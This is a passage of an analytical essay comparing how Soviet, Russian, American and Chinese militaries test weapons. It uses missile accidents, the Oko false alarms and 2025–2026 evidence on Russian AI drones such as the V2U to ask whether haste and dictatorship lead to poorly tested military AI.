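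The O-rings never caused another loss, and the R-16's fatal fault did not recur either, but the habits that had led to the Challenger launch were harder to change. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return from orbit, killing seven people, because a piece of foam had struck its wing. NASA had treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem for years. The investigating board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. A public inquiry had identified schedule pressure after Challenger, and the agency was still under it seventeen years later. This weakens the claim that openness is enough to stop accidents recurring, although Vaughan needed the open record to show that the same organisational causes had recurred.

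### What studies of many countries have found

*Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020), by Elena McLean and Taehee Whang, comes closest to directly testing whether dictatorships have worse accidents. Economic sanctions can leave fewer chances for accidents because factories run less, but companies short of money also spend less on safety. McLean and Whang argue that an elected government has more reason to enforce safety rules, since voters can remove it. They find that accident damage rises under sanctions only in non-democracies.

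The result concerns civilian industry, where voters live next to the plant. Few voters live near a missile range, and fewer know what happens there, so the mechanism should be weaker for weapons. But Russia has been under Western sanctions since 2014, and its weapons factories have to replace foreign parts. If *Do sanctions spell disaster?* is right about companies cutting costs, some of what looks like Russian haste may be due to shortages.

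Tselios and Tompkins found a smaller role for politics in *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, which used eight datasets covering 224 countries from 1960 to 2016. They compared each country with itself in other years, which removes the effect of permanent features such as geography. They found that income, education and population density mattered more than political factors, and that density had a particularly strong effect on technological disasters. They found no effect from the make-up of the government or from federalism, and only very weak evidence that the quality of governance mattered. But they did not test democracy as such, and comparing a country with its own past can reveal little about the effect of dictatorship in a state that was a dictatorship throughout.

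Dictatorship may matter mainly where it comes with weak enforcement. Enforcement can fail because inspectors take bribes or because the law gives them little to inspect. *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* (Yamamura, 2011) found across 98 countries that corruption made such disasters more likely. *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters* (Blanton and Peksen, 2018), which covered 127 countries from 1981 to 2011, found more industrial disasters in those that had liberalised their economies. Business-friendly regulation, one of the causes it tested, is as likely to appeal to an elected government as to a dictator.

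All these studies depend on governments and newspapers reporting accidents. Before 1989, anyone relying on official Soviet reports would have recorded the R-16 explosion of 24 October 1960 as an air crash that killed a marshal. Dictatorships probably hide more accidents, so a study that finds no difference between regimes may be missing the hidden cases. For the same reason, McLean and Whang's finding of greater damage in non-democracies is harder to dismiss. There seems to be no comparable study of weapons trials, and one would be difficult to do because armies in every kind of state classify their test records.

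### Dictators' armies and American near misses

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge asked why some dictatorships fight well and others badly, comparing North with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran in their war of 1980 to 1988. She concluded that it depends on what the ruler fears. Rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, restrict training, centralise command and discourage officers from sharing information, while those who fear defeat abroad more than their own generals do the opposite. Saddam Hussein moved from the first group to the second after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986. He let his best units train properly and promoted more officers on merit, and those units retook the peninsula in 1988.

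Her evidence comes from a handful of cases, and Iraq's use of chemical weapons also contributed to its recovery. Battlefield skill is different from careful testing, but honest reporting matters for both. If her argument carries over, a serious foreign threat could make a dictator want to know whether his weapons work, an effect of rivalry that Scharre's race to the bottom leaves out. That would fit Anisimov's freedom to criticise the Uran-9 in public. It fits the R-16 less well, since Khrushchev had a very serious rival and Nedelin still overrode the range's rules.

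In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to test two theories of dangerous technology. One holds that organisations can run such systems almost without accidents if they train hard, build in backups and learn from mistakes. The other holds that accidents are bound to happen sooner or later in systems that are complex and tightly linked. The American record should have been an easy case for the first theory, but Sagan mostly sided with the second.

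Some of Sagan's best evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when rivalry was most intense. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers and contractors improvised to get the first Minuteman missiles on alert before the launch system was complete. At Vandenberg, the Air Force carried out a scheduled Atlas test launch while other missiles at the base stood armed with nuclear warheads. Sagan also found that secrecy, fear of blame and inaccurate reports kept the armed forces from learning from near misses. His book came out 31 years after the crisis, so the American public waited about as long for a full account of those episodes as the Soviet public did for the R-16. However, nobody died at Malmstrom or Vandenberg, and near misses are easier to keep quiet than fatal accidents.

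Sagan's work suggests that military organisations share habits whatever government they serve. It cannot show that those habits are equally strong everywhere, because he had access to American files but there was no similar Soviet archive to compare them with.

### Speed against assurance in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Defence Department, issued an artificial intelligence strategy in a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how far an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside contracting and hiring rules, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board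 that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Hegseth wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. Seven leading projects had six months to give a first demonstration. One is to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to support decisions from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Officials were to rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact.

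Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the memorandum measures success by the rate of adoption, "not by reliability or performance". That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions and criteria for "robust experimentation". He wanted operators to try the tools and report back within days, which is a form of testing and close to the favourable reading of Soviet practice. This works well for office software, which several of the projects are, because users notice mistakes and correct them. It is riskier for software that helps choose targets, because operators may not discover that a recommendation was wrong until they have acted on it.

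The board's powers also matter for NSCAI's 2021 argument, which relied mainly on the Pentagon's published directive on autonomous weapons. The directive is department policy, not a statute. Hegseth did not mention the directive, but the wording of his memorandum would probably allow the board to waive parts of it.

Some protections are harder to remove. US law requires major weapons programmes to complete operational tests before full-rate production, though many AI tools are too small or too cheap to count as major programmes. The House and Senate versions of the 2026 defence bill called for AI governance rules and for teams to oversee and assess models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. But in May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about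 half, to 46 people.

The memorandum is the clearest recent case of a democratic government citing a race as its reason to test less. It is a statement of intent, and the department may still test its most dangerous systems thoroughly. Rivalry only partly explains the memorandum. China was already a strong competitor in AI before 2025, when the Pentagon still described careful testing as an advantage over its rivals, and the change of administration since then was larger than any change in the competition.

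## Whether a record with missiles predicts conduct with AI

Software that finds or chooses targets fails in different ways from a rocket, and engineers test it differently. The missile accidents are therefore evidence about military AI only where software can fail from similar causes.

### Which causes have counterparts

Officials can set a political deadline for software as easily as for a rocket. But a failed launch is obvious to everyone watching, whereas faulty software nearly always produces some output. A manager who has to deliver target-recognition software before a parade can hand over a version that misses half the targets and demonstrate it only on those it recognises. Any harm would come later, once troops relied on it. The manager also has a safer option than Nedelin had with the R-16, because he can deliver the software on time but limit it to advising a human gunner until the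 trials are over.

An easy test range is the cause most likely to recur with AI. The Uran-9 performed well on an open field but lost its radio link among houses. A program that learns from data can have the same problem with its test set, the images or recordings on which engineers score it. Engineers often make a test set by holding back part of the data they collected for training, so both parts have the same gaps. A program that has learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs will score well on other summer photographs, but the score doesn't measure how well it recognises tanks in snow. Enemy soldiers who work out what the program responds to will also hide it or imitate it. Bendett thought that nobody could judge the Uran-9's full effectiveness until it could carry out its mission by itself in a fast-changing battle, a much harder trial than the one in Syria.

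The R-16's crew had no tested way to drain the missile, so abandoning the launch looked almost as bad as continuing. Software on a server is much easier to stop, since technicians can switch it off or reinstall an earlier version. But the designers of a robot must decide beforehand whether it will halt, turn back or carry on when it loses radio contact, and a hurried force may never test that choice, because the radios usually work during trials. Better radio links would make such cases rarer, but the more autonomous robots that Anisimov hoped for in the longer run would also be harder to call off. An army can also gradually come to depend on software. Once its staff officers have stopped choosing targets by hand, switching off faulty software in the middle of a war may do more harm than living with the faults.

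The R-16 crew had already removed the locks and opened the membranes when somebody reset the distributor. Corresponding safeguards in an AI system include human approval before each shot, a limit on where the weapon may operate, and a barrier between practice data and real data. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, by the nuclear-forces specialist Pavel Podvig (2025), describes a breach of that last barrier at a Soviet early-warning radar in the Far East. On 13 January 1978 the radar's commander ran the combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show a visiting Party official how the system worked. The practice data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. Officers called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. A similar alarm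 followed in March 1979, when the system treated an American missile path that technicians used for calibration as a real one.

The commander in 1978 was showing off for an important guest, so nobody had to silence an objection. Nedelin did brush objections aside, and a senior officer in a software trial may find that easier. A leak of 142 drops a minute is hard to deny, but a claim that a program is right 96 per cent of the time rather than 99 depends on how the results are counted, and a superior can ask for another count. Most of the men around the R-16 stayed quiet even though their own lives were at risk, and an engineer at a desk doesn't have that reason to speak up. However, test results are easy to copy and hard to take back, so an objection about software is more likely to survive on file.

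### How many trials are enough

The largest difference is that AI software can be tested far more often than a missile. Every R-16 flight used up a missile, but a computer can run a program on thousands of recorded scenes overnight. Armies can therefore ask for evidence from thousands of trials, which missile designers could never provide.

If a program fails with probability *p* each time soldiers use it, and trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true failure rate of 1 in 100, 299 trials would all be clean slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, so testers who see that result can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, they need 2,995 clean trials. A single failure raises the number of trials required by more than half.

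| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At the 1961 pace of 22 R-16 launches in about nine months, 299 flights would have taken ten years. By the same arithmetic, the three successful flights before the Yars was deployed show only that its failure rate was below about 63 per cent. Missile designers made up for the small number of flights with engine firings, calculation and experience of earlier missiles. A force testing software faces less of a trade-off between speed and the number of tests, which is a reason to expect less haste with AI than with missiles in both Moscow and Washington.

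The numbers hold only if the trials resemble real use. A program might never misidentify a vehicle in open country but get one in five wrong in towns. If an army meets a tenth of its targets in towns, the program will get 2% of all targets wrong, twice the army's limit. It will still pass all 299 trials if the testers film every scene in open country. If they draw the scenes at random from the places where the army will fight, its chance of passing all 299 is about 1 in 400. Frames from one video are not independent trials either, because whatever fooled the program in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

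Collecting realistic scenes is slow and expensive, particularly scenes of an enemy's vehicles in an enemy's towns. Some of the time and money saved on each trial therefore goes into preparing it, and a hurried manager can skimp on that preparation unnoticed because the number of trials stays the same. Russia has an advantage because the war in Ukraine has given it more recent combat footage than any test range could, though that footage may be poor evidence about a war elsewhere.

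Software also changes after a military has accepted it. Soviet procedure discouraged changes to an approved design, and a State Commission disbanded when its work was done. Neither arrangement suits a program that its developers revise every few weeks, because a revision can introduce faults that the earlier trials could not have caught. Strictly, each new version needs 299 clean trials of its own. But repeated testing also gives an unreliable program more chances to pass. A program that fails exactly 1 time in 100 has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits fourteen versions with that failure rate, the odds are about even that at least one will pass. An army that records only the pass will overestimate the program's reliability.

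AI failures are also harder to find afterwards. When an R-16 fell 123 kilometres short, staff at the range knew the same day. If a program mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the unit may destroy the bus and report a troop carrier destroyed, so the error is recorded as a success. If the program misses a real troop carrier, nobody may ever find out. A careful force can do better, since software can store every image it processed and every label it gave, which is far better evidence than burnt wreckage. But somebody has to build in the storage, go back to the scene or find other pictures of it, and be willing to write down that the army hit a bus. Records could therefore understate the number of accidents with AI weapons, especially where the press cannot visit the scene.

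### The Oko satellites

The closest Soviet precedent for military AI was Oko, a missile warning system. Its satellites watched the American missile fields and sent what they saw to a control centre near Moscow, where a computer worked out whether a missile had taken off. Its designers were proud of automating this assessment. Oko did the job that armies now want AI to do, classifying what a sensor sees faster than a person can, though it was not AI in the modern sense because engineers wrote its rules by hand.

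*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) traces the project to a 1972 plan. The satellites' sensors could pick out a burning rocket engine against black space but not against the Earth. The designers therefore used elongated orbits from which a satellite viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc. Each satellite was in position for only about six hours a day, so a continuous watch required at least four.

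For years Oko had fewer than four working satellites. Only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, lasted more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were lost this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military accepted Oko for limited service in 1978, although it seldom had more than two working satellites. Podvig thinks the control centre, rather than the full system, probably began work that year.

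Until early 1981 the satellites were also in the wrong place to see the operational missile bases. They were most likely watching American test launches from Vandenberg in California, at nearly the same angle from which they would later view the bases. This was a clever way to test Oko against real missiles without firing any, but it mainly showed whether the system could detect a launch. To learn how often the computer would report a false launch, operators had to watch the missile fields for a long time, in all seasons and weather. They had been doing that for less than two years when the military formally accepted the system in December 1982, with seven satellites in orbit and a history of software trouble.

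Whether this was a rushed programme is debatable. The military accepted satellites and software that it knew were unreliable, but it did so ten years after the first launch, and nobody has reported a political deadline. Podvig suggests instead that in practice the military wanted a system that could detect a massive attack, and could tolerate one that sometimes missed or misread a single missile.

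Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning computer at the Serpukhov-15 control centre reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it had reported five launches and upgraded its warning to a missile attack. The alarm went automatically to the command post of the early-warning army, and apparently on to the General Staff. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but operators could see no launch in the satellite picture. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the shift, reported that the alarm was false.

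Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the cause from the satellite's orbit. At the moment of the alarm, the sun, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the satellite were in a line. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox high clouds over Malmstrom could have acted as mirrors and reflected it straight into the sensors. The designers had chosen the satellite's grazing viewing angle partly so that the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight, but in this case the angle would have made the reflection stronger. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, because it depends on whether there were clouds. It fits the military's own inquiry, which blamed the software for processing the signal wrongly in difficult lighting.

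On this explanation, all five reported launches came from the same error. Sunlight reflected off different clouds one after another, and each reflection seemed to confirm the last. A crew that treated the reports as independent would have grown more certain with each one.

Petrov said he judged the alarm false because he didn't expect a surprise attack, even in a tense year, and thought the United States would start a war with far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms. Physics Today adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual, but this can hardly have influenced his first report. The radars could detect a missile only about 15 minutes before it arrived, halfway through its flight of about 30 minutes, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says that he decided in under five minutes, largely on a guess. *Alert showed 5 US nukes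 inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) reports that Petrov also believed nobody would have objected if he had reported a strike. People admire the decision because the computer's warning and his own career interest both favoured reporting one.

Petrov's decision to report the 1983 missile alarm as false probably did not save the world. In 2000 Podvig co-wrote an article that called the incident "all but disastrous", but by 2025 he thought that writers had exaggerated the danger. He explains that Soviet leaders had rejected launching missiles on a warning alone. At most, they would have sent a preliminary command that connected the links for carrying a launch order, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. More senior officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. The unreliable warning software did little harm because the designers of the launch procedure had assumed that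 it would be unreliable.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine has since given warning data a larger role. The 2020 version allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig doubts that procedure has changed much in practice, and thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

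The Soviet military repaired its warning system quickly and properly after the false alarm of 1983, but it may not have been honest about the cause. A high-level commission investigated and reported to the defence minister. Engineers changed the software, and from 1984 one satellite stood permanently over the Atlantic, so that the missile fields were always in view from two directions and sunlight could not blind both satellites at once. But Petrov believed that the investigators had tried to make him the scapegoat to avoid admitting that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. He had an obvious interest in this version, but it could be true even if the commission found fault with the software, because investigators can blame the software in their report and still put blame on an officer's record.

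American officers caught a similar false alarm. Somebody had mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet strike into a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain command centre in Colorado, and according to *False alarm, nuclear danger*, leaders discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw satellite data. Both countries relied on people who could check the computer's conclusion against the underlying evidence. Many modern AI systems make this harder because they combine so many sources that the operator has no single picture to check.

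Podvig writes that the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems helped keep the danger down, because operators expected malfunctions and interpreted odd signals accordingly. A more reliable system would weaken this protection, because an operator who has watched a program get thousands of cases right has good reason to believe it the next time, even when the sun's position has caused a false alarm.

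### Rulers, officers and automatic weapons

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one division obeyed. Officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. This is reassuring for anyone worried about accidental war, but it might trouble a ruler, because it means that nearly all his missile commanders were prepared to disregard an order they thought was wrong.

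One argument is that a ruler who wants central control will distrust a weapon that acts by itself. Soviet nuclear practice supports this. For most of the first decade of Soviet nuclear weapons, the weapons industry kept the warheads, not the army. A separate directorate of the Defence Ministry took them over in 1958, and the early missiles stood on duty with their warheads in storage. The designers of the later command system required that an unauthorised launch be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. Leaders who took such trouble to stop people from firing weapons without permission would be unlikely to let a program do it.

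On the other hand, a ruler may want robots because they do not refuse orders or join coups. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Automation can also reduce the number of people a ruler depends on. The command rockets of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, could send launch orders to the silos without going through any headquarters.

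The same system is the best available evidence of which motive prevails, because its planners also considered automating the decision to launch. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss a fully automatic mode, popularly called the Dead Hand, in which the system would order a launch once it had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. One idea was to switch this mode on during a crisis and tell the Americans, to discourage them from trying to kill the leaders first. According to Podvig, the automatic mode did not win enough support at the top and the system never operated that way. The leaders automated the delivery of a launch order, but somebody in the chain of command would still have had to decide to give it.

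This favours the argument about control, but only for nuclear weapons, where one mistake could have destroyed the country. A wrong shot by a combat robot would harm a ruler much less, while a mutinous regiment could overthrow him, so he might weigh the risks differently. A ruler could also have both motives and want weapons that act without their local commanders but never without him, which would mean automating the middle of the chain of command. It is uncertain how far he could get, because robots need programmers, mechanics and people who hold the codes. If he replaced ten thousand soldiers with a few hundred specialists, he would have fewer people to watch, but each of them could do more damage.

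Neither motive guarantees careful testing. A ruler who automates because he distrusts his officers will be tempted to dismiss their reports of faults as disloyalty or self-interest, and he will have fewer officers at the console. At Serpukhov-15, checks of the equipment and software found no faults, and it took an officer's judgement to reject the computer's warning, based on a satellite picture that showed no missiles and his own doubts.

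## How Russia and China test military AI now

Russian forces in Ukraine use drones whose software follows and sometimes chooses targets, and Ukrainian engineers take apart the ones they recover. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders judge its testing from journals, tenders and official statements. Neither government appears to have published a test report on a weapon that uses AI.

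### Who sets requirements and runs trials in Russia

In August 2024 Vasily Elistratov, head of the Russian Defence Ministry's AI department, told an arms forum that Russia was adding automatic target tracking and remotely controlled weapons to vehicles returned from Ukraine for repair, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024). Vehicles upgraded this way may not go through the full trials that a new model would. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy*, quoting the ministry's head of innovation, reports that AI was the main theme of the 2023 forum.

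The fullest account of Russian practice is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. It is based on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

The state aviation institute GosNIIAS reportedly keeps a database for training recognition software. GosNIIAS and the drone maker Kronshtadt developed Mushtra-E, a system that lets a drone unit retrain its recognition software on its own footage. Mushtra-E checks the new footage, retrains the network and loads the new version, and it accepts only footage from the user's own aircraft. This keeps the software up to date and the footage secret. But if a unit also tests each new version on that footage, the test will have the same gaps as the training data. It is unclear whether any Russian unit uses the system.

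Much of the practical testing now happens in drone units and training schools. In August 2024 the ministry set up Rubicon, a centre whose operators both fight and teach, modelled partly on volunteer groups such as Project Archangel. In 2025 Rubicon became the flagship of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a new branch of the armed forces. That August, Archangel partnered with the arms company Kalashnikov to evaluate drones by independent designers and pick some for mass production. Kalashnikov has close ties to the drone maker ZALA Aero, so it is helping to judge drones that compete with ZALA's.

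Soldiers who will depend on a drone have good reason to find out whether it works against the enemy, but less reason to find out how often it attacks the wrong target, especially when that target is a civilian car.

Russia's published rules on military AI are limited. In 2022 the armed forces adopted a "Concept" for developing and using weapons with AI. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), by the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre on the law of war, describes it as internal guidelines on human accountability. In March 2026 the government proposed a draft AI law with risk categories, certification and liability, but it exempted defence and security. The European Union's AI Act also leaves out military systems, so the exemption is weak evidence about dictatorships in particular. More importantly, no Russian document, including the Concept, is known to set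 a maximum error rate that a targeting program must meet before the forces may use it.

### What makers claim and what others have found

The makers of Russian AI drones want orders, and Ukrainian officials want their allies to cut off Russia's supply of chips, so both have a reason to stress how capable the drones are. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) warned that it was often hard to tell whether Russia's Defence Ministry had used AI weapons at all. The evidence has improved since then, but it is still much better for some drones than for others.

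| Drone | Who describes its AI | What they describe | What others have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Its maker, Kronshtadt | Software that merges sensor data for the operator; later, swarms | No advanced onboard computer in the wreckage; no confirmed swarms |
| Lancet | Its maker, ZALA Aero, and one operator | Better recognition; automatic guidance on the final approach | Ukrainian specialists think a person steered one publicised strike |
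| Molniya | CSIS | Software that follows a target the operator has locked | Accuracy unknown |
| V2U | Ukrainian military intelligence | Software that searches for and selects targets | No modem in wreckage from late 2025; accuracy unknown |
| Shahed MS001 | A Ukrainian military official | Software that identifies targets on its own | Unconfirmed |

Kronshtadt is the clearest case of a company promising more than it delivered. From 2021 it advertised swarms in which one operator would set the mission and the drones would divide the work among themselves. In 2023 it took on a partner to write the swarm software, and at the 2024 arms forum it showed only a new airframe for the aircraft that was supposed to lead the swarm. Ukrainian soldiers told CSIS they had seen no such swarms. By August 2025 Russian industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. As with the Uran-9, the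 advertising was years ahead of the technology, and the army seems not to have gone to war with a system that did not work.

ZALA Aero's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and explodes, is a better product, but its publicity is vaguer. One operator said in an interview that he could switch on a feature called "Ira" in the last phase of an attack and that it "takes over and does the job". CSIS traced the name to IRRA, ZALA's civilian software, which finds faults in energy installations and spots fires and floods from the air. If the two are the same program, ZALA has had years of civilian flying in which to find its errors, but inspecting fixed installations is poor evidence of how well it finds tanks under camouflage nets. Elistratov has also said that technology passes both ways between the army and civilian industry, according to RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling*.

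The company has credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who watched the video thought the flight path looked as if a person was steering. The Ukrainians played down this Russian weapon but have stressed the V2U's abilities, which makes their judgements somewhat harder to dismiss as propaganda.

Volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages from foam and plywood for about $300 each. After the drone did well at the front, the state paid for mass production. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. The operator locks onto a target, and the software then follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without identifying whether it is a tank or a tractor. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, the drone still finishes the attack.

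Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure. At 2,200 launches a month, the Russian army uses the software that many times in about four days. But the launches count as trials only if somebody records what each drone hit, including the ones that went astray, and the drone destroys its camera when it strikes.

### The V2U

The V2U drone is the strongest evidence that Russia lets software choose targets. Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed it in September 2024 at a tank-school event in Kazan, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Long War Journal could not establish who made it. In June 2025, the agency said that the V2U's key feature was that it could search for and select targets by itself, and that Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence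 reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). Its computer contains a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and cameras.

Early V2U drones found their way by comparing the camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, but an operator could also fly them by hand over the Ukrainian mobile network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone*. CSIS reports that the drones Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile modems, while those from October and November had no modem or any other outside link. Without a link, the enemy has no radio connection to jam, but the operators cannot call the drone back.

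The missing modem is physical evidence that rules out an operator, but it does not prove that the software chose the target, since a drone with no radio could also fly to a fixed point on a stored map. The powerful computer and recognition program that investigators reportedly found on board make target selection the more likely explanation. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* makes a more cautious claim, that the drone could pick out Ukrainian forces by itself only if its makers had trained the software well. To check that, an engineer could copy the program from a crashed drone, but would still need realistic trials to learn its error rate.

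The best-known V2U attack may not have been autonomous. In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2Us detected a crowd of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group of drones. But the V2Us that Ukrainians examined in the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have seen the crowd and redirected the seven drones. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, draws on Ukrainian press reports of injuries at a market and may describe the same attack. If a person chose the crowd, the attack was not a software failure, though it may have been a crime.

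The evidence for the Shahed MS001, a new version of the long-range attack drone Russia adopted from Iran, is even weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relays one Ukrainian official's claim that Russia was field-testing it. Nvidia replied that its Jetson modules were not available in Russia and not designed for military use. That does not contradict the claim, since smugglers could have supplied them.

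The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) applied the conclusion in its title to both Russia and Ukraine. The V2Us without modems came down after it was published, so that conclusion may be out of date for this drone. It probably still holds for most of the others, because operators choose the targets for Lancets and Molniyas, which fly in much larger numbers.

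### Errors, withdrawals and redesigns

Russia often redesigns its drones. The Molniya-2 gained a second engine and longer range, and a later version has a satellite link. Russia removed the V2U's modem and added a reconnaissance version with a parachute. ZALA reportedly gave the Lancet better sensors and retrained its software on more data. All the published changes help a drone see, fly further or get past jamming. None is known to make it less likely to attack the wrong target, and Russia is not publicly known to have withdrawn a drone because of targeting errors by its software. CSIS says Russia has kept modifying and using the V2U despite the civilian casualties.

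Outsiders also cannot tell from the casualties how well anybody tested the software. Mako reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians in Ukraine in 2025 and injured 3,288, a 120 per cent rise in casualties from the year before. He also describes Russian operators deliberately hunting civilians with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, through which a person sees the target and stays in control until the strike. When a force attacks civilians on purpose, an outsider cannot easily separate the software's errors from the operators' choices, and the force's commanders may not try very hard to do so.

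Russia's supply problem could also cause faults that trials miss. Vladimir Putin said in November 2025 that defence must rely only on domestic AI, but Sokolov argues in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that this "AI sovereignty" depends on smuggled foreign hardware. A manufacturer that relies on smuggled parts may change the computer between batches, which would make test results from one batch a weaker guide to the next. Descriptions of the V2U differ on its circuit board. Hubina names one model from the Chinese firm Leetop, and CSIS names another. That could reflect different batches or a simple mistake.

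### What Chinese writers and tenders reveal

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts had published concerns about weak military standards in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), how it tests and evaluates weapons, and how it collects and manages data. The experts doubted whether the PLA could build AI that its users could trust, but contrary to what some Americans had assumed, many wanted it to try. CSET notes that the American armed forces seem to be struggling with some of the same problems, such as building trustworthy AI and keeping communications open in a major war.

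The sample, according to CSET, consists of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, a small part of what Chinese officers and engineers write. The writers do not speak for the PLA. Some may have exaggerated a weakness to win money for fixing it, and others may have softened a criticism to get it past an editor. The study appeared in 2024, so the articles predate much of the recent progress in AI. They are still better evidence than the American commission on AI had in 2021, when it judged Chinese testing mainly by the absence of published rules. They also count somewhat against the idea that censorship keeps Chinese experts quiet, although criticising testing in general is safer than listing the faults of one named weapon, as Anisimov did with the Uran-9.

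*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's open requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering command, communications, surveillance and targeting. According to CSET's summary, it found that the PLA emphasised offsetting American strengths and made many requests for ways to detect American ships and submarines. Such software is hard to test because the PLA can practise on its own submarines as often as it likes, but it gets few recordings of American ones, and none of how they would behave in a war.

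A request shows what the PLA wants, but not whether the supplier delivered it or anybody tested the result. The PLA presumably also keeps its most sensitive weapons out of open tenders. The awards have the same limits, but they show who does the work. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, examined who supplies AI to the PLA. Their data covered 2,857 award notices from the same two years, as Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* reports. Of the 1,560 winners named, 338 won more than once and about 1,200 won only once. A buyer who has never worked with a firm before has to rely on its own testing, which is where the Chinese experts thought the PLA was weak, but it can easily drop a poor supplier.

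Some of the newer requests involve large language models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one for a system that would command a group of uncrewed vehicles using DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Such models can give different answers to the same question if users' settings allow it, so one successful trial is weaker evidence than it would be for a system that follows fixed rules.

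The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who say the PLA is testing AI for combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets. "Testing" here may mean little more than trying things out. The researchers think Chinese state media may oversell these systems, but that the PLA is making real progress, for example with drone swarms that find and attack targets together.

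### Why China's record cannot be read off Russia's

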